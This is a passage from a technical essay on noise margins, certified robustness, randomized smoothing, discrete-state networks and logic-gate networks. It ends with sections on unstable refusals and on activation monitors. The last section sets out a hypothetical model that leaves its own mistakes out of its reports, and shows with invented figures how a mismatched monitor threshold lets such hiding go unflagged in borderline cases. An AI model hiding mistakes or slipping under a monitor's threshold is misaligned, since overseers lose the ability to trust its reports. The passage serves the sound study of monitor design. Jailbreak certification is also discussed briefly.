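Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for flat boundaries, up to a constant factor, and extended it to gently curved ones. They also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions but can pick the best change within them. That change is √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall, so it is only ten times as long when m is 1% of d. In tests on four image classifiers, with m as low as 1% of d, the average length was within 10% of this prediction. When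 they made one network misclassify a cauliflower as an artichoke, the random noise needed was plainly visible, but the shortest change was not.

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that alters the network's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. To find one, an attacker calculates how each input value affects the gap between the top two scores, then nudges every value in the direction that shrinks the gap. Each nudge has a tiny effect, but the effects of all 150,528 nudges add up, whereas those of random nudges mostly cancel out.

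With a high-dimensional input, a network can pass any number of tests with random noise even if the boundary is close to the image. High dimension doesn't by itself make the boundary close, but measurements show that it often is. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images. The top-two gap falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256.

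### Turning a gap in scores into a distance

To know how far the input can move before a gap of 10.2 disappears, one needs a limit on how fast the scores can change. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

length of the change in the scores ≤ L × length of the change in the input

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the network's worst-case gain.

Let G be the top-two gap. For the runner-up to catch up, the top score must fall and the runner-up rise by a total of G. The shortest change in the scores that does this splits the work evenly, with each moving by G/2, and has length G/√2. The input must therefore change by at least

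certified radius = G / (√2 · L)

No change to the input within this distance can alter the answer. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used the relation between the gap and L to certify large networks with little computation. This distance is the closest formal counterpart of a noise margin, since it tells us how much the input can be disturbed without changing how the output is read.

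Solving the formula for L shows that ResNet-56 must have an L of at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. Brau and colleagues compare it with a network built to have an L of 1. On the same picture, that network's certified radius was about 0.24, so its gap was about 0.34. This gap was about one-thirtieth of ResNet-56's, but the certified radius was more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 changed its answer.

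L is hard to calculate for an ordinary network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high, as with the Pythia models described earlier. If each of 50 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 600 million. Deciding exactly whether any change of a given size alters the answer is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so no known method stays fast on large ones.

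Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. ReLU already satisfies this, and a weight matrix does if it is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Training then has to widen the gap, for example with the penalty

max(0, √2 · L · ε − gap)

where ε is the radius wanted. This has the same form as the penalty that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used against rounding noise. But with L fixed at 1, the network can't satisfy it by multiplying all its scores by ten, which would widen the gap without moving the boundary.

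A logic gate can't have noise margins if its gain never exceeds 1, but these networks have guaranteed margins with a gain of at most 1 in every layer. The layers keep the disturbance from growing but don't restore the signal. Only the last step produces a discrete answer, by choosing the highest score. The margin therefore applies to that one decision, whereas each gate in a chain restores the signal so that the next gate has its full margin.

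A noise margin is also the same for every valid signal, whereas a certified radius varies by input and shrinks to zero at the boundary. Any classifier that can give two different answers has such a boundary. Circuit designers keep settled signals out of the forbidden zone, but nobody can keep photographs away from a classifier's boundary in the same way.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in a widely cited certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct. A common method for calculating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the radius.

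### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing gives a certified radius to any classifier, whatever its L. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible radius for the standard version:

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count its answer as a vote.
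3. Return the answer with the most votes.

If the winner's true share of the vote is p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ at 0.5, a 90% vote therefore certifies a radius of 0.64, and a 99% vote certifies 1.16.

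The formula gives the distance from an image to a flat boundary. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and if a share p of the cloud is on the winner's side, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image by less than that leaves more than half of the cloud on the winner's side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same vote share loses votes faster than one with a flat boundary as the image moves, so the radius holds for a boundary of any shape. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to the original classifier.

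Smoothing relies on the fact that classifiers can tolerate much larger random changes than worst-case ones. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 194, which is 300 times the radius that a 90% vote certifies. Training a classifier to cope with this much random noise is a fairly ordinary problem, and doing so gives a guarantee against any change shorter than 0.64. But noise also hides detail. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, were right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

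The radius is calculated from a sample of votes because nobody can count every possible vote. Cohen and colleagues used 100 votes to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find, with 99.9% confidence, a lower limit on its share of all possible votes. If that limit is one half or less, the program abstains.

Even unanimous votes certify only a limited radius. If the true share is p, then n votes all agree with probability pⁿ. With 99.9% confidence, unanimous votes therefore show only that

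p ≥ 0.001^(1/n)

For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, and the certified radius is 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues give 4σ as a rough figure. A thousand unanimous votes certify about 2.5σ. Even if the classifier gave the same answer everywhere, certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

Returning an answer without a radius is much faster. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. The program abstains when the vote is close, to keep the risk of naming the wrong winner below 0.1%. With two candidates and 100 votes, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who can't change the winner may still force an abstention by making the vote close enough.

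### What a close vote costs

A latch and a vote both take longer as the case gets closer, but at very different rates. Suppose that the winner's true share is one half plus a lead m. The random error in a count of n votes is about 1/(2√n), so at the 0.1% error level the lead stands out from it when

n ≈ (1.65/m)²

At that point, the program is about as likely to answer as to abstain. A latch that starts at a voltage V₀ takes τ·ln(V₁/V₀) to settle, so starting ten times closer to balance adds only 2.3τ.

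| Lead over 50% | Votes needed | Latch's start as a share of V₁ | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 | 1/10 | 2.3τ |
| 1 point | 27,000 | 1/100 | 4.6τ |
| 0.1 point | 2.7 million | 1/1,000 | 6.9τ |

A latch amplifies any lead one state has over the other, whereas votes are independent, so collecting more only averages out the noise. Voting is also harder than synchronizing because it has to identify the true majority. A synchronizer only has to settle on one value or the other, and a single vote would be enough for that.

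*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a way to use fewer votes in clear cases. After each vote, the program either stops and declares whether the true share is above or below a threshold, or asks for another vote. The program therefore has no fixed time limit, like Lamport's driver who stops in front of the tree. If the true share is exactly at the threshold, the program will usually run forever.

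### Certified accuracy on images

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and networks with a controlled L as the best current methods for changes measured by length.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest certified accuracies so far for networks with a controlled L. Their method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, which let them build networks with up to two billion parameters. On the smaller tests, they used radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

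| Test | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | | |

A second ImageNet network, trained for a larger radius, had an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. The best earlier network of this kind reached 14.2% at that radius. The progress is less impressive at a radius of 0.14, because a network with 86 million parameters and extra training images had already reached 40.7%.

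These radii are small. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one colour value over its full range, or 100 values by about 25 brightness levels each. But changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by a single level has a length of 388/255, or about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee.

Smoothing did better at radius 1 seven years earlier, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures. Later versions use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser's errors can make an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the noise that caused the most harmful errors, and report new best results for CIFAR-10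 and ImageNet.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify an image wrongly, with a probability below 0.1%, and that reducing this risk takes many more votes. When the votes are unanimous, however, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed. The amount of computation is a stronger objection. A network with a controlled L certifies an image in one run, while smoothing takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs, so most researchers have tested smoothing on at most 1,000 images.

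Smoothing also works poorly against attackers who can change every value by a small amount. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that the noise on nearly every value must grow in proportion to √d times the allowed change, where d is the number of values in the image. For a change of one brightness level in a 224 by 224 image, the noise must be on the order of 388 levels, which is more than the whole brightness range. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for any method that uses only the vote share. A method that used more information about the classifier might avoid this limit.

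### Certificates for text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that one cannot add a little Gaussian noise to a word, because a language model's input consists of discrete tokens. Researchers usually measure changes to text by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents the first text classifiers trained to have an L of 1 in this distance. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant. The classifiers are convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than the transformer. Edits come in whole numbers, so a certified radius below 1 does not cover even a single edit.

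Smoothing works on text if random word deletion replaces the noise. If each word is deleted from each copy with 90% probability and an attacker has replaced r words, all the replaced words are deleted with probability 0.9^r. The classifier then sees the same text as it would have if the original had undergone the same deletions. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most 1 − 0.9^r. For one replaced word that is 10 percentage points, so a true share above 60% is safe. For six words it is 47 points, and for seven it is 52, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six replacements. The classifier also has to work from about a tenth of the words. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats about 2,000 runs per text as standard for deletion smoothing.

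SmoothLLM applies the idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. The paper instead proposes a certificate based on measured failure rates, which is more realistic but depends on future attacks being as fragile as those measured.

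Large language models have no useful certificate based on L. Standard attention multiplies parts of its input by other parts, so its worst-case gain has no upper limit. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained modified transformers whose gain is limited. Their 145-million-parameter model with L below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the upper limit on L rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that limit, a gap of 10 between the two highest outputs certifies a radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The true L may be far lower, since the limit comes from combining the layers' constants, but certifying a larger radius from L would require proving a lower limit.

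### A stable answer can be wrong

All these certificates guarantee that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, much as restoring gates preserve a wrong bit. Certified accuracy excludes certified mistakes, which researchers can identify only because test images come with correct labels. The ImageNet network with a certified accuracy of 22.4% was wrong on 59% of images, and some of those wrong answers may have had certificates.

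A guarantee can force a mistake if the radius is too large. Inserting one word turns "the film was good" into "the film was not good", but a classifier with a certified radius of one edit around the first sentence must give both the same label.

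## Networks built to hold discrete states

Researchers have designed networks whose internal values return to "on" or "off" at every step, restoring the signal as gates do. The simplest is a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself. The layers of a network with a certified radius don't restore the signal this way.

### One neuron that holds a bit

Let x be the neuron's output, between 0 and 1. At each step,

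new x = σ(H(x − 0.5)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and H is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself. The slope of σ at its centre is 1/4, so the gain at x = 0.5 is H/4. If H is 4 or less, every starting value drifts to 0.5 and the neuron loses the stored bit. If H is above 4, x = 0.5 becomes an unstable balance point, like a latch's metastable point, and the neuron settles at a low or a high value.

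| H | Gain at the midpoint | Stable values | Largest steady disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 only | none |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.145 and 0.855 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0003 and 0.9997 | 0.27 |

The last column gives the most that one can add to x at every step, in the more harmful direction, without ever flipping the bit. At H = 8, adding 0.13 at every step raises a low neuron from 0.02 to about 0.25, where it stays. Adding 0.14 eventually flips the neuron to high, although it looks harmless at first because the value takes seven steps to rise from 0.25 to 0.30. The value passes 0.5 at the twentieth step.

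This limit is an ordinary noise margin. With the levels set where the slope of the curve is 1, inputs up to 0.28 count as low and produce outputs of at most 0.15, which leaves a margin of 0.13. As with logic gates, the loop has the same margin as an endless chain. Because the curve always rises, a disturbance that varies from step to step but never exceeds the limit can't do more harm than a constant one at the limit. A single push can be much larger without switching the neuron to its high value. After one push to 0.45, for example, the neuron returns through 0.40, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07 to its low value.

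### Tracking a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. A machine with two states can track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is even or odd. We can build it from two neurons, one for "even" and one for "odd", and start with one high and the other low. When the input is 0, each neuron takes its own last value as input, as in the example above. When the input is 1, each takes the other's last value, so the two values swap. With H at 8, one value is always near 0.02 and the other near 0.98, however long the string is.

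Omlin and Giles (1996) proved in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that a similar construction works for every finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings. If the weights are strong enough, the network accepts exactly the same strings as the machine, whatever their length.

Some machines need stronger weights because several states lead to the same next state on the same symbol. The neuron for that next state adds up the outputs of all the neurons that lead to it. If ten of these are low at 0.05 each, they total 0.5, which is already the switching point. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, give sufficient conditions for a closely related construction. Let k be the largest number of states that lead to one state on the same symbol, "low" the highest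 value that counts as off, and "high" the lowest value that counts as on. Then

σ(H(k · low − 0.5)) ≤ low

σ(H(high − 0.5)) ≥ high

These conditions are a static discipline for neurons. If every neuron has a valid value before a step, every neuron has one after it, so the values stay valid at every later step. Carrasco and colleagues themselves make the comparison with digital circuits, and they call the range between low and high values "forbidden". For k = 2, the smallest workable H is about 7.2, with low values up to 0.075 and high values from 0.966. For k = 10, the smallest H is about 11.5, and the valid ranges shrink to within 0.01 of 0 and 1. These minimum strengths leave no room for noise, so a noisy network needs stronger weights.

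Omlin and Giles' worst-case analysis implies that the required strength, H, grows with the size of the machine, but it stayed almost constant when they encoded random machines with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. Carrasco and colleagues' figures suggest why. If 1,000 transitions land at random on 1,000 states, the most that any state receives is typically five or six, compared with two or three in a machine with ten states. The minimum H would then rise only from about 8 to about 10.

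### What a robust network must contain

People choose the weights in these constructions. Networks that learned the same tasks from examples were often less stable. According to Carrasco and colleagues, the learned networks' activations formed a clear cluster for each state on strings about as long as those used in training, but on longer strings the clusters blurred and eventually merged.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed what a network needs to imitate a finite-state machine without error when noise can move its activation anywhere within some small distance. All the points within that distance must lead to the same answers, so each state of the machine needs a region of activation space rather than a single point. If two states call for different answers later, their regions can't overlap, and because the regions are closed sets, which include their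 own edges, there is always a gap between them. A network that meets Casey's conditions therefore has a forbidden zone. Ordinary language models needn't meet these conditions, because their predictions don't have to be perfectly reliable under noise.

Casey also concluded that such a network can do no more than a finite-state machine, but the proof relied on the false assumption that a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Maass and Orponen corrected the error in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* and reached the same conclusion with a different proof.

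Training with noise can produce such regions without anyone designing them. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that when noise was added to the neurons during training, the activations formed compact clusters. Each input symbol then moved the network from one cluster to another as predictably as in a finite-state machine, even though the activations were not rounded to discrete values.

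Some popular designs can't learn to restore their state in this way. Mamba and related models update a running state as they process text, and for a given input symbol the new state is an affine function of the old one (a matrix times the old state, plus a constant). In one dimension, any sequence of inputs therefore takes the state x to ax + b. If two 1s in a row must leave "even" at 0 and "odd" at 1, then b has to be 0 and a has to be 1, so a disturbed value of 0.1 also stays at 0.1. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that, in any number of dimensions, an affine model that tracks its states exactly can't shrink errors along the directions that separate them, just as a network of resistors can't restore a voltage.

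Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The three tasks were tracking parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as they changed places. Two recurrent networks with nonlinear updates were at least 90% accurate at 1,000 symbols on all three tasks. A two-layer Mamba reached that accuracy only up to 60 symbols on the first two tasks and never learned the third.

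Other affine models did much better, and a few reached 1,000 symbols on some tasks. An uncorrected error does no harm while it is small, and Chung and colleagues could predict when it would make tracking fail. This happened at around the point where the typical spread of activations for one state reached half the distance between the two closest states. If those two states are 1 apart and the spread grows by 0.002 per symbol, it reaches that point after 250 symbols.

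### What analog noise rules out

Without noise, a single number could store unlimited information in its digits, and a network could use it to do things no finite-state machine can, such as checking whether brackets match at any depth of nesting. Maass and Orponen proved that almost any realistic kind of noise, however weak, removes this advantage, even if the network has unlimited time and exact weights. Noise blurs states that are too similar, so a bounded space can hold only finitely many distinguishable ones. *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003) extended the result to a more general class of noisy machines.

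The distance noise moves a value is a poor guide to the harm it does. In an example from Maass and Orponen, noise turns every x into something very close to −x. This moves some values a long way, but the network can compensate for the change of sign. Noise that moves x a shorter distance in an unpredictable direction can do more damage.

Maass and Orponen showed that for each finite-state machine, some network can still run it without errors if the noise always stays below a certain level. Similarly, the neuron with H = 8 holds a single bit and never flips if the disturbance stays below 0.13.

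Gaussian noise has no maximum and imposes a much stricter limit. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that the answer of a recurrent network with such noise can depend only on the last r symbols of a string, for some fixed r, except for a finite set of short strings. The network can therefore tell whether a string of arbitrary length ended with a 0, but it can't reliably tell whether the string began with one.

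The proof compares two copies of a network that start in different states and then read the same symbols. At every step, the noise has at least a small probability c of moving both copies to the same new state, after which nothing distinguishes them. The chance that the copies still differ after n steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.

For a stored bit that flips with probability p at each step, the chance of reading it correctly after n steps is

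½ · [1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

If p is one in a million, this is 91% after 100,000 steps and 57% after a million. Stronger weights can make p extremely small but never zero. Engineers accept the same limit for memory cells, where thermal noise will eventually flip a bit. The limit doesn't apply to a network on a digital chip, because its rounding errors are bounded. The theorem therefore matters mainly for analog hardware.

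The theorem also doesn't apply to networks that pass an input through a fixed number of layers, because the noise has only a fixed number of chances to cause an error. Maass and Sontag showed how to make any such network of on/off threshold gates reliable without adding gates. Multiplying all the weights and thresholds by a large factor makes the signals large compared with the noise and pushes every gate onto the flat part of its curve.

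### Snapping activations to a codebook

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) builds discrete states into transformers. It gives an attention head or an MLP block a codebook, a learned list of up to tens of thousands of vectors called codes. The network replaces the head's or block's output with the sum of the k codes most similar to it by cosine similarity. If k is 1, the new output is the single most similar code.

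Suppose two codes lie in a plane at angles of 0° and 60°. An output at 10° snaps to 0°, which removes the error, whereas a logic gate would only shrink it. However, 29° snaps to 0° and 31° snaps to 60°, so a change of 2° across the boundary becomes a change of 60°. The codebook has no forbidden zone, so even an output at 29.99° snaps to a code, and the result doesn't show how close the choice was. When k is 8, the jumps are usually smaller, because a near-tie for eighth place swaps only one of the eight codes.

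The codebook also can't remove a disturbance that is already in the residual stream, because Tamkin and colleagues apply it to each block's output before adding that output to the stream. The disturbance can still push a later block's output across a boundary between codes.

To test whether codes could represent discrete states, Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of a random 100-state machine. With one code per codebook, individual codes came to represent individual states. When they replaced the MLP blocks' codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to match the new state.

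Restricting the model to discrete codes made it less accurate. The original model made valid moves between states 97% of the time, and the version with a single code at every attention head and MLP block did so only 64% of the time. Summing 128 codes raised this to 96%, but sums of many codes can represent much finer distinctions, so they are less like a few separate states.

The table shows the cost on ordinary text, measured by how often the model's top prediction was the actual next token.

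| Text | Where the codebooks were | Codes summed | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | attention | 8 | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| Children's stories | MLP | 100 | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| Wikipedia | attention | 8 | 50.5% | 46.7% |
| Wikipedia | attention | 64 | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Wikipedia | MLP | 100 | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The model for children's stories has one layer, and the Wikipedia model has 24 layers and 410 million parameters. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 46.8% on Wikipedia. Restricting each attention head to eight codes therefore reduced accuracy about as much as removing three-fifths of the parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, so the loss of accuracy in a large model could be quite different.

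### Networks that become logic circuits

After training, a differentiable logic-gate network is a digital circuit. Each neuron reads two values from the previous layer and becomes one of the 16 possible two-input gates. Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between gates directly, so during training each neuron computes a smooth version of every gate, such as a × b for "a AND b", and outputs a weighted average of all 16. When training ends, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

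This last step can choose the wrong gate. In an example from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), a neuron gives a weight of 0.4 to "copy a", 0.3 to "copy b" and 0.3 to "a OR b". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. But hardening selects "copy a" because it has the largest weight, so the neuron then outputs 0 for the input 01 instead of 0.6.

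Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved that hardening can change a network's output even when every neuron strongly favours a single gate. Suppose 1,000 neurons each give a weight of 99% to "always 0" and 1% to "always 1", and the network outputs their sum divided by ten. The soft neurons output 0.01 each, so the network outputs 1. After hardening, every neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs 0. Each soft neuron was very close to a valid level, but the sum depended on the small remainders that hardening removed. The static discipline rules this out in a circuit, where no later gate may depend on the exact voltage of a valid signal.

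Gerlach's example relies on gates with a constant output. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) found that removing those gates from the options considerably reduced the accuracy lost in hardening, and that the loss then grew only slightly with depth.

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) put the typical loss at about 3% on CIFAR-10, the set of small images used in the previous section. They cut this loss by 98% by using hard gates during training as well. At each step, they add random noise to the gate weights, and each neuron uses only the gate with the highest resulting weight. They treat the gates as soft when calculating how to change the weights. The network therefore trains with the same kind of gates it will use afterwards, and the noise favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

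Gerlach compared hardening at the end of training with hardening all the gates partway through and then continuing to train. The table gives the accuracy of the final circuits on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Hardened at the end | Hardened partway |
|---|---|---|
| Compact-S | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Compact-M | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 59.3% | 60.5% |

More complex methods, which time the hardening of each neuron separately, did no better overall. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the rest of the network adapt to hard gates.

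A small loss of accuracy in hardening doesn't show that discreteness has little effect on accuracy, because the soft network is already limited to two-input gates. The networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant in the previous section reached 92.7% on the same images, over 20 points higher than any circuit in the table. The comparison is uneven, though, because logic-gate networks are designed for fast, cheap hardware.

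Depth may help close this gap. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that randomly wired networks gain little from extra layers, even when training is stable. In their own design, each gate reads one bit from the gate before it and one directly from the image, so a chain of gates works like a two-state machine that reads one image bit per layer. Accuracy kept improving up to 150 layers, and the trained chains only occasionally changed the bit they carried.

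Every value inside such a circuit is exactly 0 or 1, so the image must first be converted to bits. An and colleagues convert each colour value into 15 bits by comparing it with 15 evenly spaced thresholds. A change that crosses no threshold has no effect on the circuit, but the smallest possible change to a value next to a threshold can flip a bit. If the colour values are spread evenly, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 256 flips about 180 of its 46,080 input bits. The circuit processes the new bits as reliably as the old ones, but it isn't guaranteed to give the same answer.

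## Borderline cases in refusals and monitors

Ordinary language models aren't built from hard gates, but the companies that run them still need yes-or-no decisions about safety. A model must answer a request or refuse it, and a monitor that reads the model's activations must raise an alarm or not. Both decisions have boundary cases, and mistakes in either direction cause problems. A mistaken refusal withholds help from someone with a legitimate need, while answering a request that should have been refused may help someone do harm.

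### How often refusals change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes lower-scoring tokens more likely to be sampled. The seed fixes the random draws. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

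Among requests with changing labels, more than half switched only between refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share of such requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, as the softmax formula predicts. If the token that begins a refusal leads the only alternative by 2 logits, the model samples the alternative 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about one time in 800 at 0.3. In Larsen's tests, 13% to 24% of requests changed label between seeds at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the top token, 5% to 12% still did. Rounding errors probably caused many of these changes, but the labelling model caused some, because it gave different labels to identical responses from Qwen 2.5 7B in at least 9 of 81 cases.

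The changes clustered on ambiguous requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Inconsistent responses about song lyrics are less worrying than inconsistent responses about weapons, so the overall figure somewhat overstates the danger. However, a user can ask again, and a model that refuses a request 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of refusing it five times in a row.

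Rewording a request can also change the decision. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four large models three versions of each of 300 requests. Two Claude models were 87% to 89% consistent across versions, and GPT-5.2 was 75%. The models refused 57% of the requests labelled "likely harmful" in advance but only 0.3% of those labelled "borderline", so their boundary wasn't where Gondil had expected it.

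Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. But each request had three versions, so its refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The gap between 40% and 60% comes from the design of the test and isn't evidence of a forbidden zone.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested harmless prompts that look risky. They generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 prompts and kept those that safety classifiers gave middling scores. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B, so the boundary between answering and refusing evidently varies widely across models. The effect of wording alone is less clear, because a rewording needed a similarity score of only 0.60 to count as having the same meaning.

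Training can improve decisions near the boundary. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training method that uses pairs of requests about the same event, one for a factual explanation and one for propaganda. According to the paper, these pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests near the boundary, while refusals of harmful ones stayed high.

### Two cut-offs on one activation

A monitor can miss a behavior if its threshold is even slightly higher than the one at which the model's later layers respond. Suppose a model writes reports on its own work, and one feature represents hiding a mistake from the user. When the feature's strength is above 0.5, the later layers cause the model to leave the mistake out of its report, but the monitor raises an alarm only above 0.6. Between these values, the model hides the mistake without triggering the alarm.

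The table uses invented numbers to show what would happen in a million tasks. In the first two rows, the strengths follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Feature strength | Mistake hidden | Alarm raised | Hidden without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly honest | 990,000 | centred on 0.1 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Clearly dishonest | 1,000 | centred on 0.9 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
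| Borderline | 9,000 | spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

This monitor would look almost perfect in a test that used only clear cases, but in use it would miss 28% of the hidden mistakes. Nearly all of the mistakes it missed would be in the 0.9% of tasks that are borderline.

Lowering the monitor's cut-off to 0.4 would leave a safety margin of 0.1 below the model's own cut-off, much as logic gates must accept weaker signals than they are allowed to send. The monitor would then catch every hidden mistake in the table, but it would also raise about 2,800 false alarms. Catching every mistake assumes that the monitor and the later layers read exactly the same strength. If the monitor's reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would still miss about 125 of the 4,500 hidden mistakes in borderline tasks.

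Ordinary training does not force the two cut-offs to agree. Developers set a monitor's cut-off by weighing false alarms against misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many users. The later layers got their cut-offs from training the model to respond well, which weighs errors differently.

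### Evidence that the readings differ

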